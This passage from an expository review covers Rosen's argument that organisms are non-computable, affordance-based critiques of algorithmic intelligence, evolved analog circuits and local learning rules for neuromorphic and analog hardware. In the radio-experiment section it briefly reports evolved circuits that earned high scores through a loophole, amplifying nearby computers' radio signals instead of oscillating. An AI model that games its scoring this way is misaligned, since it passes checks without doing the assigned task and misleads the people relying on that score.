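2. In a computable model, every role that a part plays corresponds to a separate state. A part with two roles therefore becomes two parts.
3. In a closed system some parts must have two roles. B, for example, is both a product and a maker. If the model splits B in two, it needs something else to produce the maker, which it must split in turn, and so on for ever.
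4. A computation has to finish after a finite number of steps.
5. No computable model of an organism is therefore possible.

Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho published a critique of this proof in 2006. According to *Integral Biomathics*, they argue that the proof fails because the machines Rosen contrasted with organisms do not represent what artificial-life programs can be. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie replied that they had misunderstood the proof.

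Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, solved Rosen's equations directly. They used the lambda calculus, a notation with the same computing power as a Turing machine, in which any expression can serve as a function, an input or a result. If *fA* means "*f* applied to A", the three steps are *fA* = B, ΦB = *f* and B*f* = Φ. Substituting for B and Φ leaves one equation, *f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*), which defines *f* in terms of itself. The lambda calculus has a standard operator for solving such equations, and programmers use the same kind of circular definition whenever they write a procedure that calls itself. The solution is in effect a program *f* that outputs a program B, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs *f*.

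Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, report two objections from Cárdenas and colleagues. The first is that the equations treat B as a single entity, although only some of a cell's products act as catalysts. The second is that Rosen required a computation to finish, and this one does not. Mossio and colleagues answer that the standard theory of computability includes programs that run for ever. The second objection still has some force, because Mossio and colleagues' expression for *f* only expands into longer expressions and never produces a result. But programs in a closed circle can each produce a result and stop. Programmers have written sets of three programs in which each prints the code of the next, and the third prints the code of the first.

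The regress also disappears once the model includes time. A cell's present enzymes make its future enzymes, and a simulation can calculate this in finite steps. Gatherer and Galpin ran such a simulation using a process algebra, a notation for describing interacting components. With the nutrient fixed at 1,000 molecules, their system settled at about 495 molecules of B, 286 of *f* and 577 of Φ, although *f* and Φ kept breaking down and the repair step kept using up B. The system was fragile under other settings. In one run with random fluctuations, every reaction stopped at time 500, even though the corresponding equations without randomness predicted a steady state.

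Gatherer and Galpin do not claim to have refuted Rosen, because he distinguished a simulation from a model. A simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, while a model must also have the same arrangement of causes. Mossio and colleagues accept that no computation meets this condition. The only efficient cause in a Turing machine is the head that reads and writes the tape, and no Turing machine builds its own head. The three programs that write one another likewise run on a processor that none of them made.

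Rosen's current defenders rely on this distinction. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) state that by "non-computable" they mean that no algorithmic description can fully capture how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence, not that simulation is impossible. On this reading, Rosen's argument identifies no adaptive behaviour that a program could not reproduce. Its point is that a program does not build the machine it runs on, which is true of present computers but is not obviously a limit on digital hardware. An automated factory that made all its own processors and tools would seem to be closed in Rosen's sense while running ordinary software, though Rubin and colleagues hold that no mechanism can be.

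### Uses that nobody can list

Roli and colleagues accept that a computer can run Rosen's diagram, citing the lambda-calculus solution. Their own argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent with goals finds in its surroundings. An engine block is designed to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts with its corners. The argument has five steps.

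1. General intelligence requires an agent to discover and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another. The block's weight makes it a good paperweight, but that says nothing about its sharp corners.
3. An algorithm can only draw conclusions from the objects, properties and relations that its designers defined. Anything new that it produces is a combination of these.
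4. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a truly new use.
5. Organisms do discover such uses, so some of what they do is beyond any algorithm.

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, defend a more formal version of the second premise, that set theory cannot describe affordances. Nobody could write out every use of an engine block, but a short program can print every possible string of 100 letters and spaces, about 10<sup>143</sup> of them, including "crack a coconut on the corner of the engine block". Any use that a person can describe in words is on such a list. The hard part is picking out the useful entries, and the length of the list doesn't prove that a program can't do this.

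Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to help. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would not recognize that these properties matter. If the solution takes several steps, it would have no sign of progress until the nut breaks. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck. But a crow with an unfamiliar puzzle has the same problem, and the obstacle is the time the search takes. That would make it a question of scaling, not computability, though the organism may well have better search methods.

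### Whether programs are confined to their designers' categories

The third premise is plausible for a planning program that looks up each object in a table of permitted uses, but much less plausible for one that represents things at a lower level. A simulation that tracks shapes, masses and forces needs no entry for "nutcracker", because a coconut that hits a sharp corner hard enough will break. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI described a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the players learned by trial and error. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulation allowed.

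Roli and colleagues anticipate cases like this and reply that such possibilities were already implicit in the program and its training, and that the designers chose the score it had to maximise. But if a discovery isn't truly new when it was already implicit in the rules, then organisms' discoveries aren't truly new either. The fact that an engine block can crack a coconut is implicit in the laws of physics, so the premise no longer separates organisms from programs.

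One of the best biological examples of adapting to the unforeseen raises the same difficulty. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe flatworms placed in a barium solution, which blocks channels that their cells need and quickly destroys their heads. The worms grow new heads that work in barium by changing the activity of a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. Their ancestors probably never met this problem. Yet the worms solved it with a new combination of existing genes, which is the kind of novelty that Roli and colleagues accept algorithms can produce.

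Learning systems also cast doubt on the premise. An image-recognition network receives the brightness of each pixel, and training produces internal detectors for textures and shapes that nobody specified. Roli and colleagues also say that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so its actions never stem from its own history. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that the gigabytes of weights a language model learns in training are such a history. The objection is sound, because two copies of a network with different training respond differently to the same input, as two animals with different experience do.

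A program connected to sensors can also encounter things its designers never described. In *Emergence of Organisms*, Roli and Kauffman imagine a floor-sweeping robot that hits an obstacle and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, so the robot now reaches the sockets faster. Nobody listed the dent as a possibility, but an ordinary learning rule that rewards quick recharging could strengthen any movements that use it.

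Better evidence for the argument comes from artificial life, the attempt to make digital organisms evolve. Roli and colleagues point out that evolution in programs such as Avida, where these organisms compete and reproduce, has always stalled at some level of complexity. Avida's organisms can start using new foods, but only those the programmers made edible. Natural evolution has shown no such limit. These programs did stall, but they simulated small worlds with simple physics, so their failures cannot show that every program would stall.

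The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. Roli and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's theorem. They say that no formal model can cover everything an organism might do, but that anyone can extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. If so, each behaviour is computable, even though no single model written in advance covers them all. A program does not need such a model if it revises its own as it learns.

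### Having something at stake

These replies do not refute a separate claim, that even a perfect simulation of a bacterium would not have to find food to keep the computer running. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger et al., 2024) extends this argument to cognition. An organism dies if it stops repairing itself, so some things in its surroundings matter to it. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no algorithm can fully capture how the organism picks these out.

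Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, treat self-maintenance under a flow of energy as a precondition of life and mind, to be settled before asking whether a system is intelligent. They distinguish two grades of self-maintenance. A candle flame keeps itself burning but cannot do anything about a shortage of wax, while a bacterium can sense that conditions are getting worse and swim elsewhere. Their test case is a nonliving system called a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing fine grains. The grains can form helical strings that channel the flow of charged particles, and this flow holds the strings together. If the flow stops, the strings fall apart at once, whereas a simulation of the plasma can be paused indefinitely and then resumed. Hinrichs and colleagues consider this difference decisive.

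But the ability to pause is a poor way to separate programs from organisms. Laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them years later, and clinics do the same with human embryos. The plasma depends on constant energy but learns nothing, so self-maintenance is not enough for adaptive intelligence. Whether it is necessary depends partly on what counts as a goal. Designers give a robot its goals, but organisms did not choose theirs either, since natural selection favoured ancestors that acted to survive. The remaining difference is that an organism can die if it fails to reach its goals. A digital robot that had to find its own electricity and spare parts would be in a similar position.

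Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, takes the opposite view of the material. Page proposes that all adaptive systems perform the same six operations:

- matching energy use to demand;
- selecting which inputs to attend to;
- judging whether things are good or bad for the system;
- locating itself and other things in space;
- telling itself apart from its surroundings;
- adjusting itself in the light of experience.

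Amoebae, insects and mammals carry out these operations with very different machinery, so Page concludes that "no specific physical substrate is necessary". Separate lineages of animals suggest that the operations do not depend on one kind of nervous system, but every example is made of living cells, so extending the conclusion to silicon is an inference. Page also keeps part of the biological view, holding that a machine would count as adaptive only in conditions where it had to adapt to persist.

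Pezzulo and Levin likewise treat life as a source of designs for machines. In one experiment they describe, tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails could learn from what they saw, although the new optic nerves ran to the spinal cord rather than the brain. Few present machines could cope with such a change to their bodies. Pezzulo and Levin attribute the difference to principles of construction, such as building a system from active parts that assemble themselves and continually rebuild their abilities. They expect that engineers can use the same principles in artificial systems.

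## What happens when a circuit is free to exploit its own physics?

The claim that programs are confined to their designers' categories has a counterpart in electronics. Designers treat a chip's parts as logic gates, but the parts are also metal and silicon that heat up, store charge and interfere with one another. In the 1990s engineers began using an automatic process of trial and selection to arrange these parts, without requiring the result to make sense as logic. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran the best-known experiment in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997).

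### A tone detector without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of identical cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading bits into its memory. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule and pass signals on. The experiment used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 array. Eighteen bits specified each cell, so 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit.

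The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time each cycle of the input would have made the task trivial, but Thompson supplied no clock and no timing components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds, more than 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

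The search used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection.

1. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound signal, five of each tone, in random order.
3. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two parents together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each string.
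5. It repeated the cycle for 5,000 generations.

The score rewarded partial success, which was essential. Earlier attempts that measured only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 had failed.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the best circuit was producing waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing circuits at five seconds each.

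The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were no longer working as logic gates. A gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally jumps to one of two extremes, which engineers read as 0 or 1. Engineers preserve this behavior by following design rules, such as restricting when a signal may feed back to its source. The evolved circuit was full of unrestricted feedback loops, so its voltages could vary continuously, making it an analog system running on a digital chip.

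### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed some at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. He could fix all but 32 cells at once without harming performance. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, in the bottom right, severely damaged performance, although no neighbour used the output of its logic unit.

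Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a logic diagram. The circuit's timing is also only partly understood. Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution* that it relied on a subtle analog property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge. In later tests, the circuit responded correctly to the length of a single pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, yet probes detected no activity inside it while the pulse lasted.

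Although the circuit's mechanism is hard to explain, its task is easy. A 1 kHz square wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time and a 10 kHz wave for 50. A program on the cheapest microcontroller can do the same job by counting microseconds while the input is high and reporting "1 kHz" if the count passes 150. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that unrestricted physics extends what is computable, or even that it helps with harder problems. It does show that a learning process can use effects that the chip's designers did not intend to be used. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit took up much less silicon than a human designer would need under the same restrictions, but did not compare it with a human design.

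### Moving the circuit and changing the temperature

Because no two pieces of silicon are identical, a circuit that depends on such effects might work only where it evolved. Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The original best circuit scored about 7% lower there, while another member came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, performance was perfect again. The original best circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same type.

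Temperature had a similar effect. The chip stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. The circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

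As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. Thompson and Layzell pursued robust designs in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory focused on repair in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), because future space missions would expose circuits to heat and radiation.

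A design that must work on every chip can rely only on physics that all the chips share, so it cannot exploit the peculiarities of any one chip. The alternative is to let each chip adapt separately, as Thompson's population did after its move. Each chip then needs its own training, and what it learns may be lost when the chip fails. Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation.

### A circuit that worked as a radio

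Bird and Layzell describe an experiment with even fewer restrictions. The aim was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The parts were ten transistors plugged into a board of computer-controlled switches. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but this board had none. Since ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

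Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The signals stayed steady throughout the 2-millisecond measurement, which was long enough to earn a good score. The copper tracks of the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close.

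The radio earned its score through a loophole and did not solve the assigned problem, since it would be silent in a room without computers. Still, selection had produced a radio-wave sensor from parts meant for other purposes. Some circuits in the same series depended on their surroundings in less useful ways. A few worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

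Bird and Layzell found only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in this way. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the most current flowed, and dissolved where it stopped. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day the dish grew a structure that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Other dishes came to detect magnetism or acidity.

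Bird and Layzell argue from these two cases that evolving new sensors in a simulation is practically impossible. A programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can affect which parts, and nobody would have thought to include the radio emissions of the computer on the next desk. Bird and Layzell's experience supports the practical point, because the evolved oscillators failed to oscillate when simulated, even when the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. In principle, though, as with the coconut and the engine block, a simulation detailed enough to include radio waves would not need anyone to list them as a signal.

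The limit also applies to simulated worlds, not to digital learners. In both the Sussex tone experiment and the radio experiment, an ordinary desktop computer did the learning by storing the candidate designs, altering them and choosing the winners. The surprises came from testing each design on real material. In Pask's dish, by contrast, the material itself adapted.

### Conrad's trade-off principle

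The computer scientist Michael Conrad gave a general reason to expect such circuits to be both efficient and hard to control. *Conformation-Based Computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 2003) describes it as a trade-off between programmability, efficiency and the capacity to evolve, in which a highly programmable system has to give up some of the other two.

1. A system is programmable if a person can set its starting state and its rules by consulting a finite user's manual, and the system then follows those rules exactly.
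2. The manual stays correct only if each component behaves in the same way however many others surround it. Each component must therefore respond to a fixed number of inputs, *C*.
3. In a physical system of *n* particles, every particle could in principle affect every other, which allows up to *n*<sup>2</sup> interactions. A programmable system of *n* components can use only *Cn* of them, so the usable fraction is *C*/*n* and shrinks as the system grows.
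4. Matter has its own dynamics, which do not follow a manual. To suppress them, engineers build each component from a very large number of particles. The system then needs many more particles for a given task, and so loses efficiency.
5. A program is usually a short description of a large range of behaviour, so changing one bit tends to change what the system does in many situations at once. Evolution depends on changes with small effects, and such programs rarely allow them.

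If each component has four inputs, a system of 100 components can use 400 of its 10,000 possible interactions, or 4%. A system of 10,000 components can use only 0.04%. If only one of those 10,000 components can be active at a time, the fraction falls to one in 100 million.

DNA computing illustrates the suppression in the fourth step. Researchers can encode a problem in DNA strands and solve it using the rules by which strands pair up. As Conrad and Zauner (1998) point out, they have to prevent effects that depend on how the strands fold, or the reactions in the tube will no longer match the ones planned on paper. The Sussex tone detector evolved without this suppression. The manual described its cells as logic gates, but it does not predict the behaviour of the circuit that evolved.

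The third step counts all of a material's possible interactions, including many that are too weak to matter or only add noise. The fraction *C*/*n* is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power an engineer gives up. Unplanned couplings helped in the tone detector, but the great majority of the chip's possible couplings may have contributed nothing.

Conrad and Zauner also argue from the number of possible tasks. There are 2<sup>100</sup> black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. An arbitrary rule for sorting them into two groups needs one bit per image, or about 10<sup>20</sup> gigabytes, so programmers can write down only rules that have a much shorter description. Conrad and Zauner conclude that adaptive materials can reach tasks that programming cannot, because complex behaviour is already present in the material and training only has to select it. However, training is limited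 too, since the 1,800 bits in Thompson's experiment could specify at most 2<sup>1,800</sup> circuits, a tiny fraction of the possible sorting rules. Conrad and Zauner accept that materials may be able to perform no more functions than programmable machines do, and claim only that the functions are more complex. Each experiment has to show whether those complex functions include the useful ones. Conrad and Zauner also built a tabletop device that processes signals through the changing shapes of proteins, and they say that so far it does nothing that can't be formally described.

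The fifth step is true of tightly written programs but not of all software. *The geometry of evolution* (Conrad, 1990) argues that the structures that evolve most easily have many redundant parts with many weak interactions, because evolution is fast only when single mutations can lead from one workable form to another. If a mutation has a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>, a change that needs two at the same moment takes about 10<sup>10</sup> times as long as a change that needs one. Redundancy opens more single-step routes, but the extra parts use more of the organism's energy.

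A programmer can build in the same redundancy. Conrad and Zauner concede that a programmable machine could simulate an evolvable system, though they expect this to take a very large amount of computation. Artificial neural networks do it successfully, using millions of weights that each have a small effect. Conrad and Zauner reply that nobody can really program such a network by hand, so there is no longer any reason to build it from standardised components. But they overlook that standardised components also stop noise from building up.

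### The cost of precision

The value of that advantage depends on how precise the answer has to be. In *Analog synthetic biology* (2014), Sarpeshkar compares analog and digital ways of adding two numbers inside a yeast cell. Both represent numbers as quantities of protein. Chirimuuta uses this kind of comparison, together with Conrad's principle, to argue that the brain's abilities depend on what it is made of.

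The analog adder needs two genes that produce the same protein. Each input number controls one gene, and the total amount of protein is the sum. The addition happens physically, so two genes are enough at any precision. But molecules are made and destroyed at random, which creates noise. As with the voltage on a wire, each further bit of precision requires about four times as many molecules.

The digital adder represents each bit by the presence or near-absence of a protein, and it carries digits from one column to the next as in written arithmetic. Sarpeshkar counts 17*N* − 7 different proteins in an *N*-bit adder. Each protein needs about 20,000 molecules to represent a 1 reliably and about 100 to represent a 0, or 10,050 on average. Each further bit adds about 170,000 molecules.

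The analog and digital methods both need roughly a million molecules at a precision of around 8 bits. The analog figures in the table start from that million and change by a factor of four per bit, and the digital figures come from the formula.

| Precision | Analog molecules | Digital molecules | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | about 4,000 | about 610,000 | analog, by a factor of about 150 |
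| 6 bits | about 60,000 | about 950,000 | analog, by a factor of about 15 |
| 8 bits | about 1 million | about 1.3 million | roughly equal |
| 10 bits | about 16 million | about 1.6 million | digital, by a factor of about 10 |
| 12 bits | about 260 million | about 2 million | digital, by a factor of about 130 |

The methods use equal amounts of energy at a different point, around 10 bits. A digital adder works in stages, so each stage must make and break down its proteins faster for the whole sum to finish as quickly as it would in the analog adder, and this uses more energy. At 10 bits, adding two numbers by either method would use nearly all of the cell's energy supply.

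The crossover point depends on the assumptions. If 2,000 molecules were enough to represent a 1, analog and digital addition would use the same energy at about 7 bits, though the digital adder would make more mistakes. But there is always a crossover, because spreading the bits over many quantities eventually takes less energy than making a single quantity more exact. The analog saving at low precision is a "fixed cost" in the sense used earlier, while digital hardware scales better at high precision.

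A designer can combine analog and digital computation. In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient computation mixes the two and spreads information over many wires that each carry a moderate amount. He suggested that the brain works this way. An experimental silicon chip has added 16-bit numbers by linking four analog units, each precise to 4 bits. Sarpeshkar thinks that cells probably use many interacting analog computations of 2 to 5 bits each.

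Electronic neural networks have a similar crossover. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, puts it at about 8 bits for the networks' multiplications and additions. A trained network can often work with 4 bits or fewer, which favours analog circuits. Training tended to need at least 8 bits at the time, so the case for analog hardware was weaker for training a network than for running a trained one.

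Arithmetic also accounts for only a small part of the energy used. By Murmann's figures, a digital circuit uses about 75 femtojoules (10<sup>−15</sup> joules) to multiply and add 16-bit numbers, and about 1,000 to fetch one byte from a small memory nearby. Analog arrays save energy largely because they keep the weights where the calculation happens. For networks with single-bit weights, digital chips with a similar layout came close to the analog figure of about 4 femtojoules per operation, so much of the saving came from the layout rather than from analog physics.

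## How does neuromorphic and analog hardware learn, and what does that add?

Moving a number usually takes more energy than calculating with it. A conventional computer stores weights in memory and does the arithmetic in a separate processor, so it has to move each weight before using it. By Murmann's figures, fetching a 16-bit weight accounts for about 96% of the energy of using it, even when the memory is small and nearby. Fetching a weight from a separate chip takes much more energy, and can take orders of magnitude more than the arithmetic, according to *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

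Training adds to this traffic. Backpropagation, the standard method, runs an example forward through the network's layers, compares the output with the right answer, and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The computer has to store every layer's activity until the backward pass reaches it, then read and rewrite every weight. Data centres reduce the traffic per example by processing many examples together, so that one fetch of a weight serves all of them. A robot that has to learn from each camera image as it arrives cannot group examples this way.

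Like the crossbar, Intel's digital Loihi 2 chip avoids much of this data movement by keeping weights where the calculation happens. It has 128 cores, each with its own small memory for synapses. This helps with learning only if the chip can update each synapse using signals already present there. If the update requires error signals from elsewhere, the chip has to move data again. Much of the research is therefore a search for learning rules that use only local signals.

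### Learning from spikes

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is local because it uses only the spikes of the two neurons that a synapse connects. In its usual form, the change in the weight is

- Δ*w* = *A*<sub>+</sub> e<sup>−Δ*t*/τ</sup> if the sending neuron fires first, and
- Δ*w* = −*A*<sub>−</sub> e<sup>−Δ*t*/τ</sup> if the receiving neuron fires first.

Here Δ*t* is the time between the two spikes, *A*<sub>+</sub> and *A*<sub>−</sub> set the largest possible change, and τ, often around 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect fades as Δ*t* grows. With *A*<sub>+</sub> = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a spike from the sending neuron adds 0.006 to the weight if it comes 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron's spike, and 0.0005 if it comes 60 milliseconds before. A chip can calculate these changes without storing a history of spikes. Each spike sets a number that decays, and the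 chip reads what is left when the other neuron spikes.

This rule strengthens any regular pairing of spikes, whether or not it helps with a task. A three-factor rule adds a signal about success, so that in its simplest form Δ*w* = α*rxy*, where *x* is the sending neuron's activity, *y* the receiving neuron's, *r* the success signal and α the learning rate. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, designed a variant for a network in which each neuron stores one typical pattern in its weights:

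Δ*w* = α(*rx* − |*r*|*yw*)

The signal *r* is +1 if the neuron's prediction was right, −1 if it was wrong and 0 if another neuron made the prediction. The term *rx* moves the weights towards the input after a success and away from it after a mistake. Subtracting |*r*|*yw* stops the weights from growing without limit. An earlier version of the algorithm did this by rescaling all of a neuron's weights after every update, which meant gathering them in one place. The subtraction gives nearly the same result using only numbers available at each synapse.

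### Equilibrium propagation

These rules work well for a single layer of adjustable synapses. In a network with several layers, adjusting a synapse far from the output also requires information about how a change in its weight would affect the final error. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, showed that a system that settles into a resting state can supply this information through its own dynamics. The system must have an energy function *E*, a quantity that falls as the system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

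1. In the free phase, the inputs stay fixed and the system settles. The output at rest is its answer.
2. In the nudged phase, a weak force pulls the outputs towards the right answer. Mathematically, the energy becomes *E* + β*C*, where *C* is the error and β a small number. The disturbance spreads back from the outputs through the hidden layers until the system settles again nearby.
3. Each connection changes its weight in proportion to (1/β)(ρ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>β</sup>ρ<sub>*j*</sub><sup>β</sup> − ρ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>0</sup>ρ<sub>*j*</sub><sup>0</sup>), where ρ<sub>*i*</sub> and ρ<sub>*j*</sub> are the activities of the two neurons it joins, β marks the nudged state and 0 the free state.

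Scellier and Bengio proved that as β approaches zero, this local update becomes gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Backpropagation calculates the same kind of update with a separate backward pass. Scellier and Bengio also linked their update to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a form of learning seen in biological synapses. This plasticity is roughly reproduced if each weight changes at a rate that depends on the sending neuron's activity and on how fast the receiving neuron's activity is rising. Those changes add up over the nudged phase to the update in step 3. However, the proof requires each connection to be equally strong in both directions, which is natural for a resistor but not for a synapse.

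In Scellier and Bengio's simulations, networks with one to three hidden layers misread 2% to 3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard benchmark. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) describes a later refinement that nudges the outputs both towards and away from the correct answer to get a better estimate. *PotentialEP* (2026) uses that version to train models that generate small colour images.

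The method is slow on a digital computer because the program has to calculate the settling step by step. An electrical circuit settles without this calculation. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) mentions energy savings of four orders of magnitude for circuits of resistors, but that figure is a projection, not a measurement.

### Resistor networks that train themselves

Dillavou, Stern, Liu and Durian (2021), in *Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, built a network of variable resistors that adjusted themselves by a closely related rule. The network could only produce weighted sums of its inputs, so it could not learn functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, replaced the resistors with 32 pairs of transistors. How easily a transistor conducts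 depends on its gate voltage and on the voltages at its two ends, and this second dependence lets the network learn functions that are not weighted sums. A capacitor holds each pair's gate voltage, so the network stores what it has learned as charge on 32 capacitors.

The pairs form two copies of the same network, which share the capacitors. Both copies receive the same inputs. One settles freely, while a circuit nudges the output of the other towards the right answer. Beside each pair, a small circuit compares the voltage drop across the free transistor, *V*<sub>F</sub>, with the drop across the nudged one, *V*<sub>C</sub>, and changes the gate voltage *G* at the rate

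d*G*/d*t* = (*V*<sub>F</sub>² − *V*<sub>C</sub>²) / (7.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> volt-seconds).

Suppose a network has only two adjustable transistors in a row, with 0.4 volts at the top, 0 at the bottom and the output between them. If both conduct equally well, the output is 0.2 volts. Suppose the output should be 0.3 volts, and the circuit nudges the second copy's output halfway there, to 0.25.

| | Free drop | Nudged drop | *V*<sub>F</sub>² − *V*<sub>C</sub>² | Gate change in 100 microseconds |
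|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper transistor | 0.20 V | 0.15 V | +0.0175 V² | +2.4 millivolts |
| Lower transistor | 0.20 V | 0.25 V | −0.0225 V² | −3.1 millivolts |

The upper transistor now conducts slightly better and the lower one slightly worse, so the output rises by about half a millivolt when the gate voltages are near 2 volts. Many such steps bring it close to 0.3 volts. Each transistor's circuit used only its own two voltage drops, without any information about the target or the other transistor.

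The 32-transistor network learned XOR in about five seconds. Once trained, it settled on an answer in about a microsecond and used 10 to 20 picojoules (10<sup>−12</sup> joules) per transistor. The learning circuits drew about 100 milliwatts per pair, or roughly 16 joules over the five seconds, which is a lot of energy for a function that a digital chip computes with a handful of transistors. The experiment is valuable because the network learned without a computer calculating any of the updates. A computer only chose the examples, applied the voltages and switched learning on and off. Because all the connections adjust at once, a training step should take about as long in a large network as in a small one.

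### Running the device forward and a model backward

Many physical systems have no convenient local learning rule. One alternative is to simulate the device on a computer, train the simulation by backpropagation and copy the settings to the real device, but small errors in the simulation build up from layer to layer. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, reduced this problem by running the forward pass on the real device and using the simulation only for the backward pass. Their method, physics-aware training, has five steps.

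1. The researchers feed a training example and the current settings into the real device.
2. The device produces an output, which they measure.
3. A computer compares the output with the right answer.
4. The computer uses a digital model of the device to estimate how each setting affected the error.
5. It changes the settings, and the cycle repeats.

The error in step 3 is always the device's real error, so the model's corrections only have to be in roughly the right direction. The main experiment used a crystal that converts infrared laser pulses to ultraviolet. The researchers encoded data about spoken vowels, along with the adjustable settings, in the colours of each pulse, and passed the result through the process five times. Physics-aware training identified the vowels with 93% accuracy, compared with about 40% for training in simulation alone, even though the digital model was very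 accurate.

The same method trained three systems to recognize MNIST digits. A vibrating metal plate reached 87% accuracy, and a circuit built around a single transistor reached 93%. A combination of laser optics and digital layers reached 97%, compared with roughly 90% for the digital layers alone. When the researchers removed the plate's contribution, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, so the plate was doing most of the computation.

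In all of these experiments a digital computer calculated every update, so the devices did not learn by themselves. Any energy savings would come mostly from using the trained device, because training still requires the digital backward pass. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* that training entirely in simulation is worse, because it cannot be faster or more efficient than the digital computer that runs it and is usually much less efficient than training an ordinary digital network.

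### Results from chips

*Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes Intel's original Loihi chip as the first of its kind with a programmable learning engine in every core. Hajizada and colleagues used its successor, Loihi 2, for continual learning, in which a system receives each example once and must learn from it before the next arrives. Ordinary neural networks do badly at this because learning new categories overwrites the weights that older categories depend on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

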